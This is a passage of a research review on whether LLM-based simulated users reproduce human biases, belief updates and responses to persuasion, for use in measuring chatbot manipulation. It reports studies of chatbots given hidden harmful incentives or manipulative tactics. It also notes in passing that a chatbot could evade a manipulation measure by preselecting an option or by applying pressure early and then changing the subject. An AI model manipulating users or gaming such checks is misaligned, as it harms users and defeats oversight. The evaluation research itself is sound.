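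Some evidence also suggests that the bias came from the models themselves. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version still made biased choices when given no demographics, earlier conversation or instruction to act as a participant. The decision tasks also come from a famous study, so the models may have learned the expected answers from the many descriptions of it.

The models did not reproduce how little cognitive load affected people's bias. People found the complex conversation much more demanding and took longer to decide after it, but their bias hardly changed. Making the 60/40 budget the status quo raised the share of people who chose it by 37 percentage points after the simple conversation and by 32 after the complex one. In the same decision, GPT-4.1's effect was significantly smaller after the complex conversation, falling from 1.50 to 0.89 with the plain prompt and from 0.99 to 0.60 with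 the natural one. This error did not appear with the bias-prone prompt in the budget and investment decisions, where the effects were too close to the maximum to change much, but that prompt produced a false load effect in the college decision.

### Nudges that work too well

A nudge, such as preselecting a premium plan, is a change in how options are presented that predictably influences choices without removing any option or changing the incentives much. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 on a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The baskets' contents are hidden, but the player can spend points to reveal them. Sometimes the game offers one basket as the default or suggests one.

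The nudge made one basket the default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the nudge and 88% of the time with it, a shift of 37 points. Most models were also close to 51% without the nudge, but with it GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default essentially always, a shift of nearly 50 points. A developer who compared these models with people only in the neutral version would have missed this difference.

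The gap was wider for suggestions. When the game recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. When the suggestion came after the player had picked a basket, people switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people on defaults, so hypersensitivity depends on both the model and the nudge.

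Cherep and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step changed some of their choices, and that showing them games people played made some models search the baskets more like people do. Neither remedy removed the excessive response to nudges. Examples had a similarly limited effect on objections in Huang's study.

Newer models have the same problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in an online grocery store, where they clicked through six categories and chose one of two products in each. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either switched off or set high. In one version, the store preselected a product. In another, a label said that the product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category.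 The researchers nudged half the agents towards each product, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

| Version of the store | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | about 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the label, but models differed widely. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84% and no more than chance. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time, up from 91%. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the people in the original shopping experiment did.

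Both studies tested models without asking them to play a person. The models showed biases that could carry over into a role, but a label that influences a model's shopping choices might not influence them when the model is told to play a sceptical teacher.

### The opposite finding

Other research finds that language models portray people as too rational. The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments run in 2024. The experiments used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10, with data on how many people had picked each option. The textbook rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff over many plays.

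When GPT-4o predicted people's choices after reasoning step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational choice, while people's actual choices correlated with it at 0.48. The predictions correlated at only about 0.61 with what people chose. Results were similar when the model made the choice as a participant. Without step-by-step reasoning, the answers were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

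Liu and colleagues also had models infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at up to 0.97 with those made by people. Earlier psychology research had found that people interpret others' choices as if they were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. So a simulated user can match what people expect of each other without matching what they do. This is a problem for any test in which human judges decide whether a simulated user seems realistic, because the judges may find an overly sensible simulated teacher convincing.

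The models in that study are long out of date, but later tests have found similar errors. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes an experiment in which models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a number-guessing game and expected their human opponents to be more strategic than people are. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that larger and newer models were not consistently better at this simulation, and that extended reasoning in GPT-5 didn't help. It suggests that larger models may give idealised answers that vary too little.

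Calling the models "too rational" can be misleading, though. A forecasting task in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) measures how strongly forecasts respond to the latest change in a series, where 1 means following the change completely. The rational response is 0 in a stable series and 0.94 in an unstable one. People respond at 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreact when the series is stable and underreact when it is unstable. The models erred in the same directions but responded less than people in both cases, which made them more rational than people in the stable series and less rational in the unstable one.

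### Too rational and too easily swayed

*Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, mentions in its review of earlier work that language models assume people are more rational than they are and that the models are hypersensitive to nudges. Both can be true in at least three ways, although they seem to contradict each other.

One explanation is that the studies use different kinds of task. A model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated odds, but a nudge often appears when there is nothing to calculate, and the model may treat it as a hint. Sometimes the hint is good. In the basket game, the default was always the basket with the most prizes, and the models that always took it earned about 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people. The random early suggestions were much less helpful, and every model that followed them too readily earned less than people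 did. Following a customer satisfaction label is also fairly sensible for an agent buying tomatoes, because it has no tastes of its own, whereas a person who prefers the other tomatoes has a reason to ignore the label.

Whether a model shows human biases also depends on the type of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 standard questions about preferences, such as how they weigh gains and losses, and about beliefs, such as how they judge probabilities. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like, less rational answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly.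 A simulated user built on such a model might respond to the threat of losing progress much as a person does, but notice a missing control group that a person would overlook.

The third explanation is that language models are too consistent. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, repeated a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between standard office work and an alternative such as working from home at a different wage. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually, whereas the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other and then made the same choice nearly every time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes in its literature review that models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

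A simple formula shows how this consistency can produce both errors. Suppose the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·d))

where d is how much better A seems than B, and k is how consistently the chooser picks whatever seems better. The choice model of Carroll and colleagues has a similar parameter. Let k be 1 for people and 20 for a simulated user. If A is better by 0.2, people choose it 55% of the time and the simulated user 98% of the time, which looks very rational. Now suppose A is worse by 0.2, but a label saying that most people choose it adds 0.4 to its appeal. The share of people choosing A rises from 45% to 55%. The simulated user goes from 2% to 98%. The label adds the same amount of appeal in both cases, but the simulated user looks almost perfectly rational without it and absurdly gullible with it.

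Greater randomness would make such a simulated user less extreme, but random variation differs from human variation. In the original job experiment, an estimated 25–30% of applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random. For the language models in Saxena and colleagues, the estimates were all below 10% and mostly near zero. Inattentive people might miss the terms of a free trial, so a simulated user that reads every line can't represent them.

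Saxena and colleagues found that the best "decision models", a new type of model that outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of options, reproduced the gradual shift better than language models did. They also came closer to the overall spread of people's answers in a household spending survey and in economic games, though language models were better at matching the most common answer in the games. Decision models can't write the teacher's side of a conversation, so a developer could perhaps use a language model for the conversation and a decision model for the final choice. But the decision models were as attentive as the language models, so the simulation would still leave out people who skim.

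### What an error of size does to the definition

Suppose a developer counts an excess shift of more than 10 points as manipulation, and three changes of wording move people by 5, 12 and 30 points. Two of the changes would count as manipulation when tested on people. All three would count when tested on a simulated user that reacts two and a half times as strongly as people, and none would count when tested on one that reacts a quarter as strongly.

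| Change of wording | People | Over-sensitive simulated user | Under-sensitive simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the trial "free" instead of "no charge" | 5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Presenting the premium plan as the default | 12 | 30 | 3 |
| Repeated warnings about lost progress | 30 | 75 | 7.5 |

The second and third changes are manipulative when judged by people's responses. When judged by the over-sensitive simulated user's responses, all three are, so the developer would stop the chatbot from using harmless wording. With the under-sensitive one, none are, not even the warnings that move people by 30 points. Both simulated users shift in the same direction as people every time and rank the three changes correctly, so a test of only direction or ranking would pass them both.

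A developer could correct errors this regular by moving the threshold to 25 for the first simulated user and 2.5 for the second, but the experiments with nudges suggest that the errors are not always so regular. Gemini 1.5 Flash followed early suggestions far more often than people did and late ones far less often. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored preselected products, although the customer satisfaction label still influenced every model tested. If Gemini 3.5 Flash kept these biases when playing the teacher, a preselected premium plan would register as harmless and the remark that most people choose premium as serious pressure. No single threshold would correct both errors, and a chatbot penalised for influencing this simulated user could avoid the penalty by preselecting the plan. The developer would need to compare the simulated user's responses with people's for each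 tactic separately, and repeat the comparison whenever the underlying model changed.

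## Whether simulated users update beliefs like people

A simulated user gives a reliable excess shift only if its opinions change as a person's would. In the app case, the real teacher's rating of paid tools starts at 40 and rises to 46 after the neutral conversation or 61 after the one with pressure. A simulated teacher's rating might start at 70 instead. It might change when the real teacher's would not, or change in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. It might also reach 61 for the wrong reason, for example because of the trial result when the real teacher was moved by the talk of lost progress. A developer who checked only the final rating would miss that error, and the simulation would then mispredict the teacher's response to conversations with a different mix of arguments.

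### One simulated user per participant

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a single belief update. They asked 391 people in the UK how much they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Half of the participants saw each topic's statement in a negated form. For each topic, participants then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, gave their stance again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

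Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated every participant. The prompt gave the person's demographics, personality ratings, familiarity with the topic and real starting stance, followed by the same comments. The simulated final stances differed from the real ones by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points, depending on the model.

Most models put too many people at the neutral position and too few at the extremes. They also changed stance more often than people did, but in smaller steps. People often kept their original stance, so the average change was only slightly larger in the simulations.

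None of the models could predict which comments a person would find convincing. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, average agreement between a person and their simulation was between −0.04 and 0.02. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because participants disagreed widely about the comments. But the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating. Pohl and colleagues add that the comment someone ranks first isn't necessarily the one that shifted their opinion.

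The models did much worse when they weren't given the real starting stances. All six guessed too few strong opinions from the rest of the persona prompt. After they updated from these guesses, all six had final stances that differed significantly from people's on average, even the models that had done well before.

The rest of the persona prompt had no consistent benefit. When the researchers removed the demographics, the personality ratings or both for three of the models, the average error sometimes rose and sometimes fell. This information could not help much, because almost none of it predicted how much the real participants changed their minds. Even so, simulations by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B changed their stance by different amounts depending on how agreeable the persona was, although agreeableness made no noticeable difference among the real participants. A developer who relied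 on these simulations might conclude, without evidence from people, that agreeable users need extra protection from manipulation.

More detailed personas may not solve the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) simulated people using their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the simulated answers correlated with the person's own at only 0.20 on average, and they were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without the personal information.

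### Why a small average error is not a match

In their main test, Pohl and colleagues subtract each person's final stance from the simulated one and average the differences. The average was 0.01 points for GPT-5 mini. Only Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.12, differed significantly from people after a correction for testing six models. The researchers describe the other models' updates as faithful to the human data.

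That conclusion is too strong. If a model places one person a point too high and another a point too low, the average difference is zero. A non-significant result also doesn't show equivalence. To show that, the researchers would have had to set an acceptable error in advance and then show that the true error was smaller. When they compared the full distributions of final stances, they found significant differences for all six models. In a further experiment, larger models generally predicted individuals better, but a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters passed the test of averages while one with 122 billion failed it.

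Gemini 3 Flash's average difference from people was only −0.02, but on basic income, its simulated participants' change of mind depended heavily on how the survey worded the statement. They lowered their support by 0.54 points if the statement favoured the policy and by 0.05 if it opposed it. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

The models' errors of 0.64 to 0.90 are not enough to show that they predict people better than a rule that assumes nobody changes their mind. That rule's error is the average size of people's changes. Pohl and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.87 for those changes, which is compatible with quite different averages. For example, if 60% of stances had stayed the same, 25% had moved by one point, 10% by two and 5% by three, the standard deviation would be 0.86 and the rule's error would be 0.60, lower than that of any of the six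 models. If the shares were 45%, 33%, 18% and 4%, the standard deviation would be 0.87 and the rule's error would be 0.81, higher than that of some of the models.

Even if the no-change rule scored well, it would be useless as a user model, because it gives every conversation an excess shift of zero. The problem is that the measure can reward predicting too little change. Whenever more than half of the people who start at a given stance stay there, predicting "no change" for the whole group gives a lower average error than any other single prediction. A simulated user could therefore improve its score by responding less to everything it reads.

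Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this kind of mismatch in a much larger dataset of 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 psychological interventions meant to influence climate beliefs and behaviour. Three small, older models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with errors 1.07 times as large, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects (treatment effects) were 2.1 times as large. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the lowest errors on individual answers but made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. An excess shift is also a treatment effect, so a developer who chose a simulated user for its accuracy on individual beliefs could get a worse measure of manipulation.

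Li and Ji also found that simulated behaviour followed belief too closely. The correlation between climate beliefs and actions was 0.11 among people, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and up to 0.75 with others. A simulated teacher who came to believe that paid tools were worthwhile would probably be more likely to sign up than a real teacher with the same belief.

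### Simulation drift

Participants in Pohl and colleagues' experiment updated their stance once per topic. In a longer simulation, each round starts from the belief produced by the previous one. Since the models did well only with real starting stances, an error in the first round means the second starts from a belief the person never held. Pohl and colleagues call the gradual departure from human beliefs "simulation drift". They infer it from their single-round results and did not measure it over several rounds.

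*DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark of group discussions, offers some evidence from longer exchanges. It records the messages and private beliefs of 2,788 people in 697 groups over several rounds. Simulated groups converged on a shared opinion much more than the real ones did. Training three small models on the human discussions reduced the excess convergence, but the models still didn't change opinions quite as people do. Drift could produce these results, but so could simulated users that agree too readily in every round, without any build-up of errors.

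A simple model shows what drift could do to a long conversation with a chatbot. Suppose each message pushes the simulated user's belief by m, and the belief also slips a tenth of the way towards the neutral point of 50:

bₜ₊₁ = 50 + 0.9(bₜ − 50) + mₜ

The starting belief still cancels out of the excess shift if the two conversations are equally long, but the effect of each message shrinks by a tenth with every later exchange. If the chatbot's pressure adds 15 points and six ordinary exchanges follow, only 15 × 0.9⁶, or about 8, remain, whereas a real user might have kept all 15. With a threshold of 10 points, the conversation would not be flagged, so a chatbot could avoid detection by applying its pressure early and then changing the subject. Developers could reset the simulated user to a real person's belief after each message, but they would need turn-by-turn records of what people believed.

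### Arguments that changed someone's mind

Pohl and colleagues picked the comments that people in their study read, and those people may not have cared about the topics. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used arguments that people had sought out on the same Reddit forum, where someone who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. Chen and colleagues matched 3,016 replies that had directly earned a delta with 3,016 replies to the same posts that had not. Eight models read each post and reply and decided whether the poster's view had changed.

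In the main test, the models played the poster. Their agreement with the real outcomes, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The test was designed so that half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, which means the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 50% of the time, and would be right more often on the forum if most replies there fail to change the poster's mind.

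The outcomes are also imperfect, because the dataset records a failure even if the poster ignored a good reply or changed their mind only after further discussion. No human readers attempted the same task, so the highest realistic score is unknown. But the models' predictions agreed with one another more than with the posters' responses (κ from 0.19 to 0.55), which suggests that the models judged persuasiveness in similar ways and that noise in the data was not the only problem.

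The researchers looked for the source of the disagreement along three dimensions, starting with the wording of the posts and replies. Long replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. When a reply used words that were absent from the post, people were more likely to change their minds and models were less likely to. Confident words such as "certainly" helped persuade people but made no clear difference to the models. Chen, Chen and Li also say that models respond more than people to formatting such as bullet points, but the estimated effects were almost the same for both, though the effect for people fell just short of statistical significance.

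The second dimension, whether the claim under debate was about facts, values or policy, made no consistent difference. The third was the persuasive strategy. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of people and, on average, 24.3% of simulated posters. This was the largest gap, but it is based on only about 60 replies. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, persuaded 57.1% of people and 65.9% of simulated posters. The evidence here is better, with roughly 900 replies. If the same tendencies carried over to the app conversation, a simulated teacher might give too much weight to the clinical trial and too little to the fear of losing progress.

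Chen, Chen and Li then asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight became less likely to say that a reply had persuaded the poster. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classed about 80% of replies as persuasive when it played the poster, but only 20% when it observed. In fact, 50% of the replies had persuaded the poster, and the model's accuracy was similar in both roles, at about 54% and 53%. The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster is persuaded more often because assistants tend to agree with whoever is addressing them.

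The change of role also lowered success rates more for replies that used reasoning (by 24 to 26 percentage points) than for the rest (by 14 to 20 points). An observer and a role-player built from the same model could therefore disagree about which of two conversations had more influence, as well as how much each had. Observers weighed most features of the text more like people do than role-players did, but they were not reliably better at predicting who would change their mind.

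### Choosing whom to follow

People also choose whom they listen to. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people from an earlier experiment on political misinformation. In each of three rounds, participants rated a true or false statement from 0 to 4, saw how others had rated it, could revise their rating, and then chose whom to follow. Twelve open-weight models went through the same steps, given each person's demographics and personality ratings but not their real starting belief.

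The simulated starting beliefs again matched the real ones poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.31. People's average rating was 2.25, while models trained to reason before answering averaged 1.45. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising the false ones.

The simulated participants changed their ratings more than people did, and usually conformed more. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far a participant's first rating was from the others' average and how far the participant then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly for eight of them, and close to zero for the other, Qwen3-4B. These figures may overstate the models' conformity, because both distances are calculated from the first rating. If a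 model gave an inaccurate first rating and later corrected it, the change would look like conformity, and the researchers used settings that made the models' answers more random.

In the last step, nine models chose whom to follow, and the average rating of the accounts they picked closely tracked that of real participants' picks. But the simulated participants usually chose accounts further from their own starting beliefs, at an average distance of 1.14 points compared with 0.95 for people. Proma and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce people's preference for like-minded others. The models' inaccurate starting beliefs might be enough to explain the greater distance. If a model follows the same accounts as the real person but starts from the wrong belief, those accounts will tend to be further from its starting belief than from the person's.

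### Which errors cancel

Some of these errors disappear from the excess shift. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, present a model by Perkowski that shows which ones. Adapted to conversations, it treats the simulated belief after conversation c as the real belief plus three errors:

simulated b(c) = real b(c) + p + e(c) + noise

Here p is an error about the person that stays the same in every conversation, and e(c) is an error that depends on the conversation. The noise averages out over many runs. Subtracting the result for the baseline conversation c* removes p:

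simulated excess = real excess + e(c) − e(c*)

The estimate is right on average if e is equal in the two conversations, which a low overall error doesn't guarantee. If a simulated user is 4 points too high after pressure and 4 points too low after the neutral conversation, its average error is zero, but its excess shift is 8 points too large.

The table applies this to the teacher, with invented numbers for each error.

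| Simulated teacher | After neutral conversation | After pressure | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the real teacher | 46 | 61 | 15 |
| 8 points too low in both | 38 | 53 | 15 |
| Starts at 70 instead of 40 | 73 | 80.5 | 7.5 |
| Final beliefs 40% closer to neutral | 47.6 | 56.6 | 9 |
| Conforms too much to "most people" | 46 | 73 | 27 |
| Ignores the talk of lost progress | 46 | 51 | 5 |

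The error from a wrong starting belief would cancel if a given conversation moved everyone by the same number of points. The third row assumes instead that each conversation closes a fixed share of the gap to 100, 10% for the neutral one and 35% for the one with pressure. Someone who starts at 70 has less room to move, so the excess halves. Perkowski's model allows for such cases, where the error about the person changes their reaction to the conversation. The errors then cancel only if they balance out across the population. The pull towards neutral doesn't cancel either, because it moves stronger beliefs further and so shrinks the difference between the two final beliefs.

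Errors about particular arguments are the least likely to cancel, because the two conversations contain different arguments. Only the version with pressure includes the remark that most people choose premium, so a simulated teacher who conforms too readily overreacts in that conversation but not in the other. The failure to rank comments is therefore more worrying for a definition of manipulation than the pull towards neutral, which a developer might be able to estimate and correct.

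If simulated users change their beliefs too often and by too little, the average excess can still be correct while the simulation misses the people most affected. Suppose pressure moves 20 people in 100 by 60 points and does not move the rest. A simulation in which all 100 move by 12 points has the same average, but nobody in it exceeds a threshold of 15 points, whereas 20 of the real people do.

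The risk that a base model simulates a different person in each conversation also applies to other models. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found that changing the treatment in a simulated experiment also changes details the prompt leaves unspecified. For example, a chatbot that pushes a premium plan might lead the model to simulate a wealthier teacher. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking for this with questions whose answers the treatment should not change. A developer could ask the simulated teacher about income and age after both conversations, then specify in the prompt whichever differed.

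Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model how the experiment works, including what varies between conditions. In their study of how prices affect demand, this improved results for every model they tested. It is less suitable for studying manipulation, because a simulated teacher who knows that the chatbot may be applying pressure is likely to resist it more than a real teacher who doesn't know.

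## Whether simulated users are influenced by the same conversations as people

Simulated users agree only slightly with people about which written arguments change minds. A conversation with a chatbot that has its own aim is harder to simulate, because the chatbot adapts to each reply.

### Conversations with a hidden incentive

Shen and colleagues had each of their 1,035 participants choose an everyday question about health, money, work or study, privacy or relationships, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the chatbot. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot. Two had a prosocial one, such as encouraging healthy ways to cope. The last two gave balanced pros and cons and left the decision to the user. One version in each pair used a profile of the participant to tailor its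 advice.

At each turn, the software randomly chose three tactics, such as guilt, talk of losses or an appeal to authority. The four chatbot versions with an incentive could use one of them or none. The harmful and prosocial versions could therefore use the same tactics for different ends.

People's beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction on the 100-point scale. Some rose and others fell, so the median change was near zero, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief moved in the harmful direction. In a smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot, the beliefs of 115 people moved by an average of 15.8 points. Participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

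Measuring an excess shift requires a baseline conversation, and the two neutral versions are close to one. One could subtract the average shift under the neutral versions from the average shift under a harmful incentive, although the paper doesn't do this.

Eight of the nine automated detectors of manipulation and persuasion had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the shift. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the shift's size.

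### How much of the shift a model can predict

Shen and colleagues then asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the statement, the starting rating and the full conversation. The last row of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how well a rule that assumes nobody changes their mind would have predicted the final ratings.

| Predictor | Correlation with real shift | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
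|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 |
| "No change" for everyone | none | 15.7 | at least 22 |

By average error, only GPT-4o clearly beat the no-change rule, and two of the models did slightly worse than it. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, is kinder to the models. If a forecaster predicted the average shift for everyone, this error would equal the standard deviation of the shifts, about 22.4. GPT-4o's was 20.0, so the share of the variation between people that it explained is

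1 − 20.0² / 22.4² ≈ 0.20

The other four-fifths remained unexplained. By the same calculation, Llama's predictions explained only 4%, even though their correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4o's. They were partly in the right order but on the wrong scale, and a developer with human data could correct much of the scale error by rescaling them.

Some of the unexplained variation may be impossible for any model to predict, because people don't place a slider at exactly the same point each time. The study didn't measure how much their ratings vary without a conversation. But the starting rating gave the models some information about the shift that didn't depend on the conversation, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95. The study didn't test how well the starting rating alone would have predicted the shift.

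This also complicates the comparison with the detectors, which didn't use the starting rating. The main detector results also cover only the size of the shift, while the predictions include its direction. The persuasiveness rating correlated at 0.095 with the signed shift, so the predictors were still well ahead, but some of their lead could come from the starting rating.

Giving the models profiles of the participants, including their demographics, personality and moral values, did not consistently improve the predictions. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, while the correlations of the other three models barely changed. With the profiles, all four models predicted slightly lower final ratings on average. This reduced the bias of Gemini and Llama, which had predicted ratings that were too high, and increased the bias of the other two.

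Accuracy also depended on the version of the chatbot. GPT-4o did best when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and a profile of the user (a correlation of 0.54). All four models did worst when the chatbot had a prosocial incentive and a profile (0.18 to 0.34). Each version had only about 170 participants, so chance may explain part of the gap. Llama overpredicted the shift, which made its errors larger for harmful incentives than for prosocial ones, so the errors would not cancel out when calculating the excess shift.

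The models had an easier task than simulating the user, because they could read what the real person had written. If the teacher wrote "fine, I'll try the premium plan", a fairly weak model could guess which way the rating went, whereas a model playing the teacher would have to decide whether the teacher would write that at all. The correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 therefore probably overstate how well the same models would have done as simulated users. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict better.

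### What a human benchmark has to measure

Chatbots can change more than people's beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs, behaviour and manipulative attempts separately in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Their 10,101 participants read the one-sided flip cards, talked to a chatbot with a covert goal, or talked to one that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus, which they believed was real money, for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial.

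The table shows what percentage of the people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot changed sides, and what percentage of everyone committed money.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
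| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Changes in belief did not reliably lead to spending. In the health studies, the chatbot with manipulative tactics changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but hardly any more people paid for a supplement. A simulated user that matched people's beliefs could still mispredict their purchases, especially since simulated behaviour tends to follow belief more closely than real people's does.

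Manipulative attempts also did not reliably predict effects. In the policy conversations, when the model was instructed to manipulate, the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic more than tripled, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which was not a significant difference. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more.

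These correlations don't show that fear backfires, because a chatbot may appeal to fear when a user is already resisting and was less likely to change sides anyway. Labelling errors can also hide a real link, and the language model that identified tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

Testing simulated users against people from one country may not be enough. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely to take action, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A simulated user tested only against Americans could misestimate both the size of an effect in India and the relation between belief and action there.

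### Relying on an unfinished answer

One influence experiment has a direct comparison between people and simulated users, although it involves a single decision and no conversation. In Rel-A.I., by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2025), 50 people saw questions and the opening words of a chatbot's answers, which sounded certain, fairly sure or unsure. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the rest of the chatbot's answer or look up the answer themselves. The questions came from college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law.

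In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same 90 questions to simulated users built on open models. These are the average reliance rates over the five subjects for people and two of the larger models.

| Opening words | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm certain it's") | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Fairly sure ("I think it's") | 54% | 33% | 22% |
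| Unsure ("I'm not sure it's") | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Both models put the three wordings in the same order as people did but responded less strongly. Changing the wording from unsure to certain raised people's reliance by 77 percentage points and Mistral Small's by 32. If a chatbot pressured users through confident wording, a penalty based on Mistral Small would reflect less than half of the effect on people.

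Three of the four models in this test ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a simple rule, built after seeing the human results, scores 0.94 by ignoring the subject and giving every question the human average for its wording. The models' high correlations mostly reflect the unsurprising fact that people rely more on confident answers than on unsure ones.

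The models did poorly on the smaller differences between subjects. When the chatbot sounded fairly sure, people relied on it more for algebra than for philosophy (60% against 53%), while Mistral Small did the reverse (28% against 45%). Mistral Small's average error on these differences was 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would have given about 3.5.

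Personas made simulated users more accurate on one measure and less accurate on another. When Wang and Hu gave Phi 3.5 mini, a smaller model, descriptions of people with different habits and knowledge, its average error in reliance rates fell from 37.8 points to 20.0, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. Examples from similar respondents had the same mixed effect in Li and Ji's study.

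Wang and Hu conclude that their results don't establish that simulated users can predict even the direction of a change in reliance. That seems right for small differences, though the models did get the direction of the large wording effect right. The study tested no frontier models, and its human data came from only 50 people, without records of individual choices. It is better evidence that a high rank correlation can mislead than of what the best current models can do.

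### Whether persuasion tests agree with one another

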